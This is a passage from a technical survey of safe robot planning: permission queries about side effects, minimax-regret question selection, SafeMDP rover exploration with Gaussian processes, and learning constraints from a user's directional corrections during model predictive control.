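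Zhang and colleagues' robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission. It may not dirty the carpet, no matter how likely it is that the owner wouldn't mind. This is stricter than Chou and colleagues' belief-based planner, which may cross ground that is probably safe.

To plan under this rule, the robot solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its variables are occupancy measures. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot passes through three different states in turn, their occupancies are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The program is

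$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a) + \mathbb{1}[s' = s_0] \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.}$$

Under the first constraint, the robot can be in a state only as often as it arrives there from other states, plus one visit if it starts there. The second constraint is the safety rule, which sets the occupancy of every dirty-carpet state to zero. The first constraint then forces the occupancy of any action that might lead to a dirty-carpet state to zero as well. If that leaves an earlier state without a permitted action, its occupancy also becomes zero, so the program removes dead ends without a separate deletion step. The robot's policy is to choose each action in proportion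 to its occupancy in the solution.

When the user gives permission, the robot drops the corresponding zeros and solves the program again. The difficulty is the program's size. Ten carpets that can each be clean or dirty have 1,024 combinations, and a room of 36 cells raises that to 36,864 states, not counting the switch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program can be intractable for large problems, and that faster approximate methods may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality or both.

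### Questions that cannot matter

Each possible set of answers has a best permitted policy. Zhang and colleagues call these the dominating policies, and a feature is relevant only if at least one of them changes it. The example has four dominating policies. If the user allows everything, the robot crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, it moves the first box and opens the inner door. If that box is locked as well, it moves the second box instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks round them and opens only the door. No set of answers would make it worth moving a third box or opening an exterior door, so the robot never asks about those.

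The algorithm that finds these policies starts by assuming that everything is allowed. It plans, notes which unknown features the plan changes, and then plans again with those features locked in various combinations. Many combinations need no new plan. For instance, the best unrestricted route touches only the carpet, so locking a box doesn't affect it. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the algorithm plans for only five. In the worst case, the number of plans still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

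### Choosing a question by its worst-case regret

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most $k$ features, and the user answers for each feature separately. Let $q$ be the set of features in the question and $c$ the set that the user would in fact allow the robot to change. After the answer, the robot may change only the features in both sets. Let $u(q,c)$ be the value of its best policy under that limit. The maximum regret of a question is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a different one:

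$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\, \big[\,u(q',c) - u(q,c)\,\big].$$

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret query. It can find this question without estimating how likely each answer is.

To put numbers on the example, say the carpet route takes 6 steps, the route with the first box 9, the route with the second box 10, and the route that opens only the inner door 12. A detour that changes nothing takes 20. With $k = 2$, the possible questions compare as follows:

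| Features in the question | Worst case | Regret in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Carpet locked, first box and door free: the robot takes 12 steps when 9 were possible | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Carpet locked, first box and door free: 20 steps when 9 were possible | 11 |
| Any two without the carpet | Only the carpet free: 20 steps when 6 were possible | 14 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the inner door. The carpet and the first box are on the two fastest routes, but permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door behind it.

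Zhang and colleagues prove two results that shorten the search. If the robot asks about the first box and the door, the worst case is that only the carpet is free. Every other question that omits the carpet does at least as badly in that case, so the algorithm can skip them all. The algorithm can also stop adding features to its list of candidates once the worst case for every question it can form from the list involves only features on the list.

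Earlier work used the criterion for problems where the reward itself is unknown. The system in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) asked users about the rewards of individual state-action pairs. It asked nothing about most pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones, and it reached a near-optimal policy with an average of less than one question per unknown reward value. It needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

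Zhang and colleagues tested their version on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Crossing a carpeted cell carried no penalty and crossing any other cell carried a random one, so the robot usually stood to gain from permission to cross carpets. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search over questions in every case, though the search scaled so badly that they plotted its running time only for questions of up to three features. A greedy method, which adds features to the question one policy at a time, was faster than their algorithm and often nearly as good for short questions.

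The greedy method did worse when the robot could ask about an intermediate number of features. The gap was largest when it could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about almost everything, the choice of question hardly mattered. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, there are three carpets and the robot can ask about two. Under the greedy method, it asks about both carpets on the best route and risks a regret of 10, while a better question limits the regret to 1.

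### Finding a safe plan, or proving that there is none

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. In the test grids, the left column and top row never contained carpets, so a safe plan always existed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops the assumption that the robot starts with a safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to minimize the average number of questions it asks until it finds a safe policy or determines that none exists. The robot needs an estimate of the probability that each unknown feature is free.

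Standing still violates no side-effect rule, so the linear program also needs a condition that the robot reaches its goal. With $S_G$ for the goal states and $\delta_G$ for the required occupancy, this is

$$\sum_{s \in S_G,\,a} x(s,a) \ge \delta_G.$$

If the program has a solution with every unknown feature locked, the robot has a safe policy. If it has no solution even with every unknown feature free, no answer from the user can make a safe policy possible, so the robot stops and tells the user that it cannot do the task safely.

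In the paper's worked example, two routes both change one shared feature. For illustration, suppose both routes disturb a carpet, one also moves a box, and the other also opens a door. Disturbing the carpet is allowed with probability 0.5, and moving the box and opening the door are allowed with probability 0.6 each. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be safe asks about the box or the door first, because those permissions are likelier, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 on average, because a "no" rules out both routes and no more questions are needed.

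Zhang and colleagues' general method for finding such questions uses the irreducible infeasible set, a concept from linear programming. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines it as a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. One way to find such a set is to delete constraints one at a time and check after each deletion whether the rest can all hold. For the robot, it is a minimal set of locked features that blocks every route. The carpet alone is one such set, and the box and the door together are the other. An engineer can relax a constraint to make a program feasible, but the robot has to ask the user, who may refuse.

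A safe policy exists when every blocking set contains at least one free feature. None exists when every route contains at least one locked feature. The robot doesn't know in advance which of these it will end up proving, so it scores each feature $\phi$ by its expected progress towards both:

$$h(\phi) = p_{\text{free}}(\phi)\,\frac{\text{blocking sets with } \phi}{\text{all blocking sets}} + p_{\text{locked}}(\phi)\,\frac{\text{routes with } \phi}{\text{all routes}}.$$

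The carpet scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and the box and the door score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the carpet. After each answer, it crosses off the blocking sets or routes that the answer has resolved and rescores the remaining features.

This score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the carpet is free with probability 0.9 and the box and door with probability 0.1 each, the robot still asks about the carpet first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second score also accounts for the probability that any safe policy exists. With this score, the robot asks about the box first, because refusals for both the box and the door are likely and would show that no safe policy exists. It then needs 2.09 questions on average.

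The condition Zhang and colleagues use to find blocking sets is too narrow as written, because it requires a set to share exactly one feature with each route. Suppose one route crosses carpets A and B, another crosses B and C, and a third crosses A and C. Locking A and B blocks all three routes, and freeing either carpet opens one, so A and B form a blocking set, but they share two features with the first route. No set meets the condition in this case, so a robot that followed it literally would conclude that nothing was blocked and stop asking. It would not take an unsafe route, because the linear program would still find no solution. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses minimal hitting sets to give the general relation for conflicts between goals in planning. For the robot, these are sets that share at least one feature with every route and would no longer do so if any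 feature were dropped.

In random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot needed nearly as few questions with either score as with the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than computing either score. The second score performed slightly better than the first but took slightly longer to compute. Simpler rules were competitive only when nearly all the carpets were likely to be free or nearly all were likely to be locked. In a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to list the routes and blocking sets, so it worked with an incomplete list. The ranking of the two scores stayed the same.

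### Harm that depends on the whole trip

A rule about single features cannot express that a side effect is acceptable in small amounts. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driverless car that goes fast through puddles. The user may tolerate occasional splashes but not frequent ones. As with the paint-soiled cloth, the state lacks the necessary information, here a count of past splashes, because it is irrelevant to navigation.

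The system learns the severity of harm from complete trips that a person or another source of feedback has labelled as harmless, mild or severe. The predictor is a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. At each step it receives a few facts, such as whether the car is in a puddle, near pedestrians or moving fast, and moves to another node with some probability. Its current node is its memory of the trip. When the trip ends, it outputs a severity. The system estimates the probabilities with expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden sequence of nodes and refitting the probabilities to that estimate.

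The planner then adds the controller's node to the state. A state becomes a pair $(u,s)$ of node and ordinary state, so whatever the controller remembers is available at every step. The same kind of linear program works with occupancies $y(u,s,a)$. For each category of harm $c$, it computes the expected discounted frequency $y(c)$ and requires

$$y(c) \le \alpha_c,$$

where the user chooses $\alpha_c$ and zero forbids the category. The user also sets how much of the task's original value the planner may give up to meet these limits.

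In a simulated driving task, harm was mild if the car sped through puddles with nobody near for more than a quarter of its route, and severe if pedestrians were near. A seven-node controller trained on 300 trips classified 89% of new trips correctly. The original policy caused severe harm on every run. With both limits at zero, the new policy caused none in 10,000 simulated runs, even when it could give up only 15% of the task's value. In a second task, a robot pushed a box across a room with a rug, and harm depended on how much of the rug it dirtied. The planner found no solution when it could give up 15% of the task's value, but avoided all harm at 20%.

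The limits apply to harm that the controller predicts, so they might not prevent harm from a type of trip that it misclassifies. The training data must also include harmful trips. Like Papadimitriou and Brown's bad demonstrations, these are safe to collect only in a simulator.

### What the questions leave out

All three methods depend on a designer to choose the features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has them from the start and that the user understands them, and Srivastava and colleagues assume a function that turns each step into the facts their controller needs. Treating unknown features as locked protects only the things that the model represents. Zhang and colleagues' introduction mentions a cat that can escape through an open door. If the model includes the door but not the cat, the robot asks "May I open the door?", and a user who is not thinking about the cat says yes.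 Tsai and colleagues' example of a lamp cord caught round a pitcher involves the same kind of omission.

Another simplification is to assume that the answer about one feature gives no information about any other, and that permission is all or nothing. Zhang and colleagues discuss an exception to each. If all the boxes are known to have the same status, the robot need ask about only one. A door may be "revertible", meaning that the robot may open it if it closes it again before the end. The basic program would forbid opening such a door even briefly. In their test with revertible doors, the robot using the greedy method asked two questions about the same door, seeking permission to leave it open. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step.

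More detailed permissions make the search much larger, so Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations. They defend these by arguing that a poorly chosen question cannot make the robot unsafe, because safety depends on how the robot plans after the answer. This argument holds for approximations in choosing what to ask, but not for a mistaken assumption that all the boxes are alike, which would change which moves the robot treats as permitted.

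Both of Zhang and colleagues' papers assume that a user's "yes" is always correct. If one permission in twenty were mistaken, a plan that relied on two of them would have nearly a 10% chance of causing a side effect the user did not want. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include unreliable answers in a related decision. A robot that has failed at a task can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. The simulated person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for a repair, 10 more if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80%, it should act, because the expected penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting.

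The break-even point is about 59%. It rises to 82% if a question costs 1, and the robot should never ask if a question costs 10. Pathak and Krishna found that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. They recommend that engineers use measured accuracy and stated costs to decide whether the robot should ask.

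Users also tire of questions. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of features in one study and the number of questions in the other, but they count every question equally, regardless of when the robot asks it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds that penalty. *MIGU* (2026) allows a single yes-or-no question about what an instruction refers to. The robot asks it only if the expected benefit, minus the effort and delay, is greater than the expected benefit of acting on its best guess.

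The form of the question also matters. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose between formats, such as asking the user to approve an action, rank two actions or correct the robot as it moves. Each format requires some effort and has a probability that the user will respond. In simulation, corrections taught the robot to avoid side effects with the least feedback, but they require someone to watch constantly. The user's answers must also be accurate. The robot learns side effects as penalties to weigh against reward, rather than as constraints.

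Weighing losses in this way can permit an action that nobody has approved. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a decision rule for robots controlled by language models. The robot executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to execute it. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, and refuses when that probability is below 40%. In written tests with three small models, robots following the rule executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, the rule's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods.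 But the robot will execute an instruction without asking even when there is up to about a 5% chance that it is unsafe, which Zhang and colleagues' robot would never do.

Recent standards for software agents are closer to Zhang and colleagues' rule. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does not count silence or earlier approval for different work as permission. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) is more lenient about actions that the user can still undo. An agent may act on an assumption if it has verified the assumption, if the user has confirmed it or authorised the action anyway, or if the agent discloses it while the action is still reversible. By that standard, a robot could open the inner door and mention it afterwards if closing the door would undo any effects. It could not treat a box of glasses the same way, because they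 might break, or open the door if a cat might get through.

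## A rover that learns which terrain is safe as it drives

A rover on Mars has nobody nearby to watch or ask about which terrain is safe. Because of the communication delay, NASA's Mars Science Laboratory can drive 20 metres before it receives new instructions from Earth. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore let the rover measure the constraint itself. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts the rover in a small area known to be safe and uses measurements from there to decide which neighbouring ground the rover can enter.

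The rover knows where each move would take it, but not whether the destination is safe. A state $s$ is safe if its safety value $g(s)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. The rover can take a noisy measurement of $g$ only in states it visits, so it has to judge whether each new state is safe before it can measure $g$ there.

### A prediction with an error bar

To do this, the rover uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each location a predicted value $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The engineer supplies a kernel $k(s,s')$, which sets how closely the values at two locations are related. After measurements $\mathbf{y}$, and with an average value of zero assumed beforehand, the prediction is

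$$\mu(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(s).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(s)$ relates $s$ to each measured location, $\mathbf{K}$ relates the measured locations to one another, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The error bar depends on where the rover measured but not on the values it measured.

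In their Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues model the height of the ground with a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and a length-scale of 14.5 metres, roughly the distance over which heights are related. With their kernel, one height reading reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 metres one metre away, 4.1 metres at five and 8.5 metres at 14.5. They allow a climb of at most 0.47 metres per metre, so the rover needs several readings close together before it can certify a step as safe.

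The lower and upper confidence bounds are

$$l(s) = \mu(s) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s), \qquad u(s) = \mu(s) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s),$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the rover more cautious. If a later measurement would loosen a bound, the algorithm keeps the earlier, tighter one.

### Expanding the safe area

SafeMDP also assumes that safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. A state is certified if a state $s'$ in the area already open to the rover, $\hat S_{t-1}$, has a high enough lower bound to cover the distance between them:

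$$S_t = \{\, s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge \tau \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1} \,\}.$$

Suppose a rover starts at A in a row of five squares, A to E. The safety value is the firmness of the ground, which must be at least 5 and changes by at most 2 from one square to the next. The true values are 8, 8, 7.3, 6 and 4. For simplicity, assume every reading matches the true value. A single reading has an error bar of ±0.5, and four readings in the same square reduce it to ±0.25.

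| Readings | Lower bound in that square | Guaranteed in the next square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, once | 7.5 | 5.5 | B certified |
| B, once | 7.5 | 5.5 | C certified |
| C, once | 6.8 | 4.8 | D not certified |
| C, four times | 7.05 | 5.05 | D certified |
| D, once | 5.5 | 3.5 | E not certified |

The rover measures C again because C's upper bound after one reading is 7.8, and a true value that high would guarantee a firmness of at least 5.8 at D. Turchetta and colleagues call a state like C an expander because a favourable measurement there could certify a new state as safe. The upper bound at D is 6.5, which would guarantee only 4.5 at E, so the rover stops because more readings at D could not certify E.

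When there are several expanders, the rover takes the shortest path through certified ground to the one with the widest interval between its bounds. The rover gains the most from each measurement this way, but Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that it can mean long drives between measurements.

### Getting back out

Now suppose that D lies at the foot of a ledge. The rover can drop from C to D but cannot climb back. D is firm enough to be certified, yet once there the rover can only stay put or drive onto E, which is too soft. SafeMDP prevents this by opening a state to the rover only if the rover can reach it in one step from $\hat S_{t-1}$ and can also get back. The states that can return to a set $\bar S$ in one step, through certified states $S$, are

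$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, \bar S) = \bar S \cup \{\, s \in S : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads into } \bar S \,\}.$$

Applying this repeatedly allows longer return routes. D has no such route, so the rover stays at C.

An anonymous reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2016) asked why a robot needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. A rover parked at D is safe in Oh and colleagues' sense, because it can stay out of the failure set permanently by not moving, but it can't explore any further. The return condition protects the rover's ability to keep exploring as well as the rover itself. However, it also excludes any region that the rover can enter but not leave, however large and safe that region is.

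The idea of preserving a way back comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which compares it to a skier avoiding a valley that has no lift. Their planner requires a minimum probability of being able to return. On Martian terrain with uncertain heights, where a return could not be guaranteed, a planner that required a 98% probability covered more ground than one without the requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. The constrained planner took about 3.6 times as long per step. Turchetta and colleagues reduce the computation by treating safety and reachability separately, although two of the NIPS reviewers complained that they had not tested their method against Moldovan and Abbeel's.

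### What the guarantee requires

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters a state below the threshold. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it has identified as safe every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start with accuracy $\varepsilon$. This guarantee excludes safe ground beyond an uncrossable strip, because no algorithm could reach it safely.

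The proof assumes that the starting area is safe, that measurement noise is bounded and that every move has a known, certain outcome, but real vehicles break down. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) models faults in a solar-powered rover with a Poisson distribution, so there is always some chance of a run of faults long enough to exceed any fixed safety margin. The planner cannot guarantee that the rover will reach a safe region, so it maximises the probability of getting there.

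The safety value must also be smooth. Besides the limit $L$, the proof needs a bound $B$ on how irregular $g$ is relative to the kernel. The width of the error bars then follows from

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about $g$. These error bars are enormous. For a 5% chance of failure, at the hundredth measurement, they extend more than 360 standard deviations either side of the prediction even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1. A rover that used them would hardly move.

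In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which by their formula gives error bars of about 1.4 standard deviations. They say this choice aims for safety at each iteration, not over the whole drive. They also certify states directly from the Gaussian process's lower bound and use $L$ only to find expanders. The experiment therefore tests a less cautious algorithm than the one in the proof.

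### The test on Martian terrain

The simulated rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, taken from a real height map of Mars and divided into one-metre squares. It could move up, down, left or right. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the simulated one was limited to 25° as a safety margin. The limit applied only to climbing, so the rover could descend into a crater within the limit and then be unable to climb out.

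Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, going around the crater and avoiding a steep hill. It left out some safe moves near the crater because it did not have enough data to certify them.

The other versions show what each part of the algorithm contributes. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. When it had the return condition but no safety threshold, it treated every square as reachable, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that went to the most uncertain safe location, whether or not that location was an expander, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

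These results come from a single patch of ground. Turchetta and colleagues also acknowledge that, at this map resolution, they had to tune the model's settings to make the rover both safe and effective. An engineer can tune them in a simulation by trying again after a failure, but not with a rover on Mars.

### When to stop exploring

SafeMDP only maps safe ground, but a rover also has a task, such as collecting scientific data. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add an unknown reward, modeled with its own Gaussian process. Their rover first expands its safe area and then looks for the highest reward inside it. If it finishes mapping the safe area before seeking reward, it may spend much of its time certifying ground it has no reason to visit.

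The early-stopping rule tests whether expanding the certified area could lead to more reward. The planner solves a hypothetical problem in which the rover may also enter every state that could still turn out to be safe. It gives certified states the lowest plausible reward and uncertain ones the highest. If the best policy still stays inside the certified area, further exploration for safety cannot increase the reward, so the rover stops exploring for safety and starts maximizing reward.

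For example, suppose that C is certified and gives a reward of at least 6 per step, while D is uncertain. With Wachi and Sui's discount factor of 0.9, staying at C forever gives a total discounted reward of at least 60. If D gives at most 5 per step, the rover stops exploring. If D might give 9 per step, staying there could give a total of 90, so the rover continues exploring.

This rule is optimistic because it assumes that every uncertain state is safe. A more practical version multiplies the value of entering a state by the probability that it is safe. If D has a 50% chance of being safe, the rover chooses C. The formula applies this probability again at every step the rover would spend at D, although one visit would show whether D is safe. Even with a 95% chance that D is safe, the value of staying there is about 59, so the rover still chooses C. Wachi and Sui prove that the optimistic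 rule leads to a near-optimal reward, but they don't prove this for the practical one.

The practical rule nevertheless did slightly better in the Mars simulation, which used a 40-by-30 grid of real terrain and a randomly generated reward. The table gives the total reward as a share of what a rover with complete knowledge would collect.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Early stopping, weighted by probability | 0.81 |
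| Early stopping, optimistic | 0.78 |
| Earlier method that pursues safety and reward together | 0.59 |
| Full safety exploration, then reward | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, which ignores reward | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action, so the differences in reward come only from how the rovers spent their time. Stopping exploration early recovered more than half of the reward lost by exploring fully. Pursuing both aims at once also beat full exploration, but Wachi and Sui note that such a rover can get stuck with a mediocre reward if it hasn't expanded its safe area enough.

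### Beyond the grid

SafeMDP keeps a list of certified states, and the number of measurements in its guarantee grows with the number of safe states. This is manageable for a map, but a drone's state includes its position, speed and tilt, and a grid with ten values for each of six variables would have a million states.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) extends the return condition to continuous systems by allowing exploration only where a safe backup strategy exists. A drone might begin by hovering. With more data, it could fly slowly enough to stop whenever it detects an obstacle, and only later fly fast.

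Recent methods avoid the list. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) checks the Gaussian process's prediction at each state it evaluates. Higher safety values mean more danger, so a state counts as safe when the upper bound is below the threshold. The method has no separate $L$, and the kernel's length-scale determines how far a measurement extends the safe area.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to model an unknown part of the system's behaviour. The method constructs a set of states in which the system can remain indefinitely with probability at least $1-\delta$. A nominal planner searches for the most uncertain states, and a safety filter checks its actions.

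*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) builds exploration into the planner's objective instead. At each step the planner optimises a short sequence of actions by minimising

$$J = -\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{j} \sigma_j(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the planned state and action at step $t$, and $\sigma_j$ is the model's uncertainty about component $j$ of the next state. The minus sign draws the system towards uncertain regions, while the safety constraints remain hard limits. An exact Gaussian process has to handle a matrix with a row for every measurement, so it slows down as data accumulates. The method replaces it with a cheaper approximation based on trigonometric functions. In one set of tests the planner could choose a new starting state after every exploration step, and in the other it had to continue from wherever the last action had left the system,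 as a rover would.

### Misjudged smoothness and changing ground

All these methods depend on assumptions about ground that the rover has not measured. In the row of five squares, suppose there is a soft patch at D with a firmness of 4. Firmness then drops by 3.3 from C to D, more than the assumed maximum of 2. The readings at C are the same as before, so the rover certifies D at 5.05 and drives into the patch. The error bar doesn't reflect the danger because it was calculated from the wrong assumption.

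Setting $L$ to 4 would cover such a drop, but then even a perfect reading of 8 at A would guarantee only 4 at B, and the rover would never leave its starting square. One of the NIPS reviewers objected that engineers rarely know $L$ in practice, and that a high value chosen for safety would slow exploration. The reviewer added that $L$ is often infinite. A robot arm is unharmed just before it touches an obstacle and may be damaged as soon as it does. The safety value would change gradually if it were defined as the distance to the obstacle, but the robot would then need a sensor to measure that distance.

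Ground can also change after the rover has certified it. SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, which is reasonable if the terrain is fixed. But if B softens while the rover is at D, the map still includes a return route through B. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) adds time to the kernel, so the Gaussian process predicts how safe each place will be in future. The safe area may still shrink until the rover has no safe action left, so the algorithm also redefines the safe area to account for these predictions.

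The rover needs less new information when the change is in the rover itself. If a damaged wheel lowers the steepest safe climb from 25° to 15°, the rover can apply the new limit to the heights it has already measured and recompute the safe area without moving. But if it is at the bottom of a 20° slope when this happens, it may have no permitted way back.

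## Learning a constraint from a user's corrections during motion

No sensor measures how close a waiter robot can come to a diner before the diner feels uneasy. A user who struggles to state this limit or demonstrate the whole task may still be able to nudge the robot when it gets too close. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a method that learns a constraint from these nudges while the robot is moving, using only the direction of each nudge.

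### Planning a few steps at a time

The robot plans online with model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller finds the sequence of actions that minimizes its objective function over a short horizon, then carries out only the first action. In one of the robot-arm tasks, the horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the arm plans two seconds ahead and carries out only the first 0.1 seconds of each plan.

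The engineer writes the task as a cost $J(\xi)$ for each plan $\xi$. The unknown constraint is a weighted sum of features:

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0.$$

The engineer chooses the features in advance, for example functions of the gripper's height and tilt, and the robot learns their weights $\theta$. The first feature has a fixed weight of 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change which plans the constraint permits.

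A logarithmic barrier then puts the constraint into the cost:

$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big).$$

The plan's safety margin is $-g_\theta(\xi)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the barrier adds 0.35 to the cost at a margin of 0.5 and 2.3 at a margin of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. No reduction in $J$ can therefore offset crossing the boundary, whereas a large enough reduction could offset a fixed penalty, such as one for crossing a rug. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the robot further from the boundary. However, the barrier enforces only the boundary that the current weights describe, and that boundary may be wrong.

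### What a push to the left rules out

Xie and colleagues assume that a correction $a$ points, on average, in a direction that lowers $B$ under the true weights. At the current plan, the true weights must therefore satisfy

$$\langle a, \nabla J\rangle + \frac{\gamma}{-g_\theta}\,\langle a, \nabla g_\theta\rangle \le 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which the correction raises the task cost, and the second is the rate at which it changes the barrier cost. If a user pushes the robot away from its goal, the push must increase safety enough to make up for the lost progress. Pushing twice as hard doubles both terms, so the size of the push makes no difference.

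As a simplified example, suppose a robot can choose its next position directly, $x$ metres to the right and $y$ metres forward. $J$ is half the squared distance to a goal at (1.25, 1.25). A rug with a straight edge lies somewhere ahead, and to avoid it the robot must stay where $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 y \le 1$. Each weight is between 0 and 2, so the possible weights form a square. The robot starts with the weights at the centre of the square, (1, 1), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ its optimal position is (0.25, 0.25).

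The user now says "left". Each metre to the left would raise $J$ at a rate of 1, so the robot keeps only those weights under which moving left lowers the barrier cost at least as fast:

| Weights | Rate at which moving left lowers the barrier cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): edge straight across, 1 m ahead | 0 | Ruled out |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.4 | Ruled out |
| (1, 1): current guess | 1 | On the dividing line |
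| (1.8, 0.6): rug mostly to the right | 2.25 | Kept |

In general the rate is $0.5\,\theta_1/(1 - 0.25\,\theta_1 - 0.25\,\theta_2)$. Requiring it to be at least 1 gives

$$3\theta_1 + \theta_2 \ge 4,$$

a straight line that cuts the square in half. The robot takes its next weights from the centre of the largest ellipse that fits in the remaining half, which is (1.5, 1). These weights put the edge of the rug 0.67 metres to the right instead of 1 metre. The planned position moves to about (−0.01, 0.41), so the robot goes left and also further forward.

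The line always passes through the current weights, because the current plan minimises $B$ under those weights and a small push in any direction therefore leaves $B$ unchanged to first order. If the weights were near a corner of the remaining region, a correction might remove only a sliver. Taking them from the middle ensures a substantial cut whichever way the user pushes. In 50 simulated runs on a pendulum task, choosing from the middle took 11.76 corrections on average, against 11.88 when the robot picked at random from the remaining weights. The random choice varied more from run to run and has no comparable guarantee.

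Xie and colleagues assume that users intervene before a violation, so each correction also rules out weights under which the current plan would already be unsafe. In the example, this requires $\theta_1 + \theta_2 < 4$, which excludes only the corner (2, 2).

### A bound on the number of corrections

With $r$ weights, a correction leaves at most $1 - 1/r$ of the volume of possible weights. If the weights that the user would accept include a ball of radius $\rho$, the remaining region cannot become smaller than that ball until the robot has found acceptable weights. The number of corrections is therefore at most

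$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho^r / \text{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil,$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the initial box of possible weights and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

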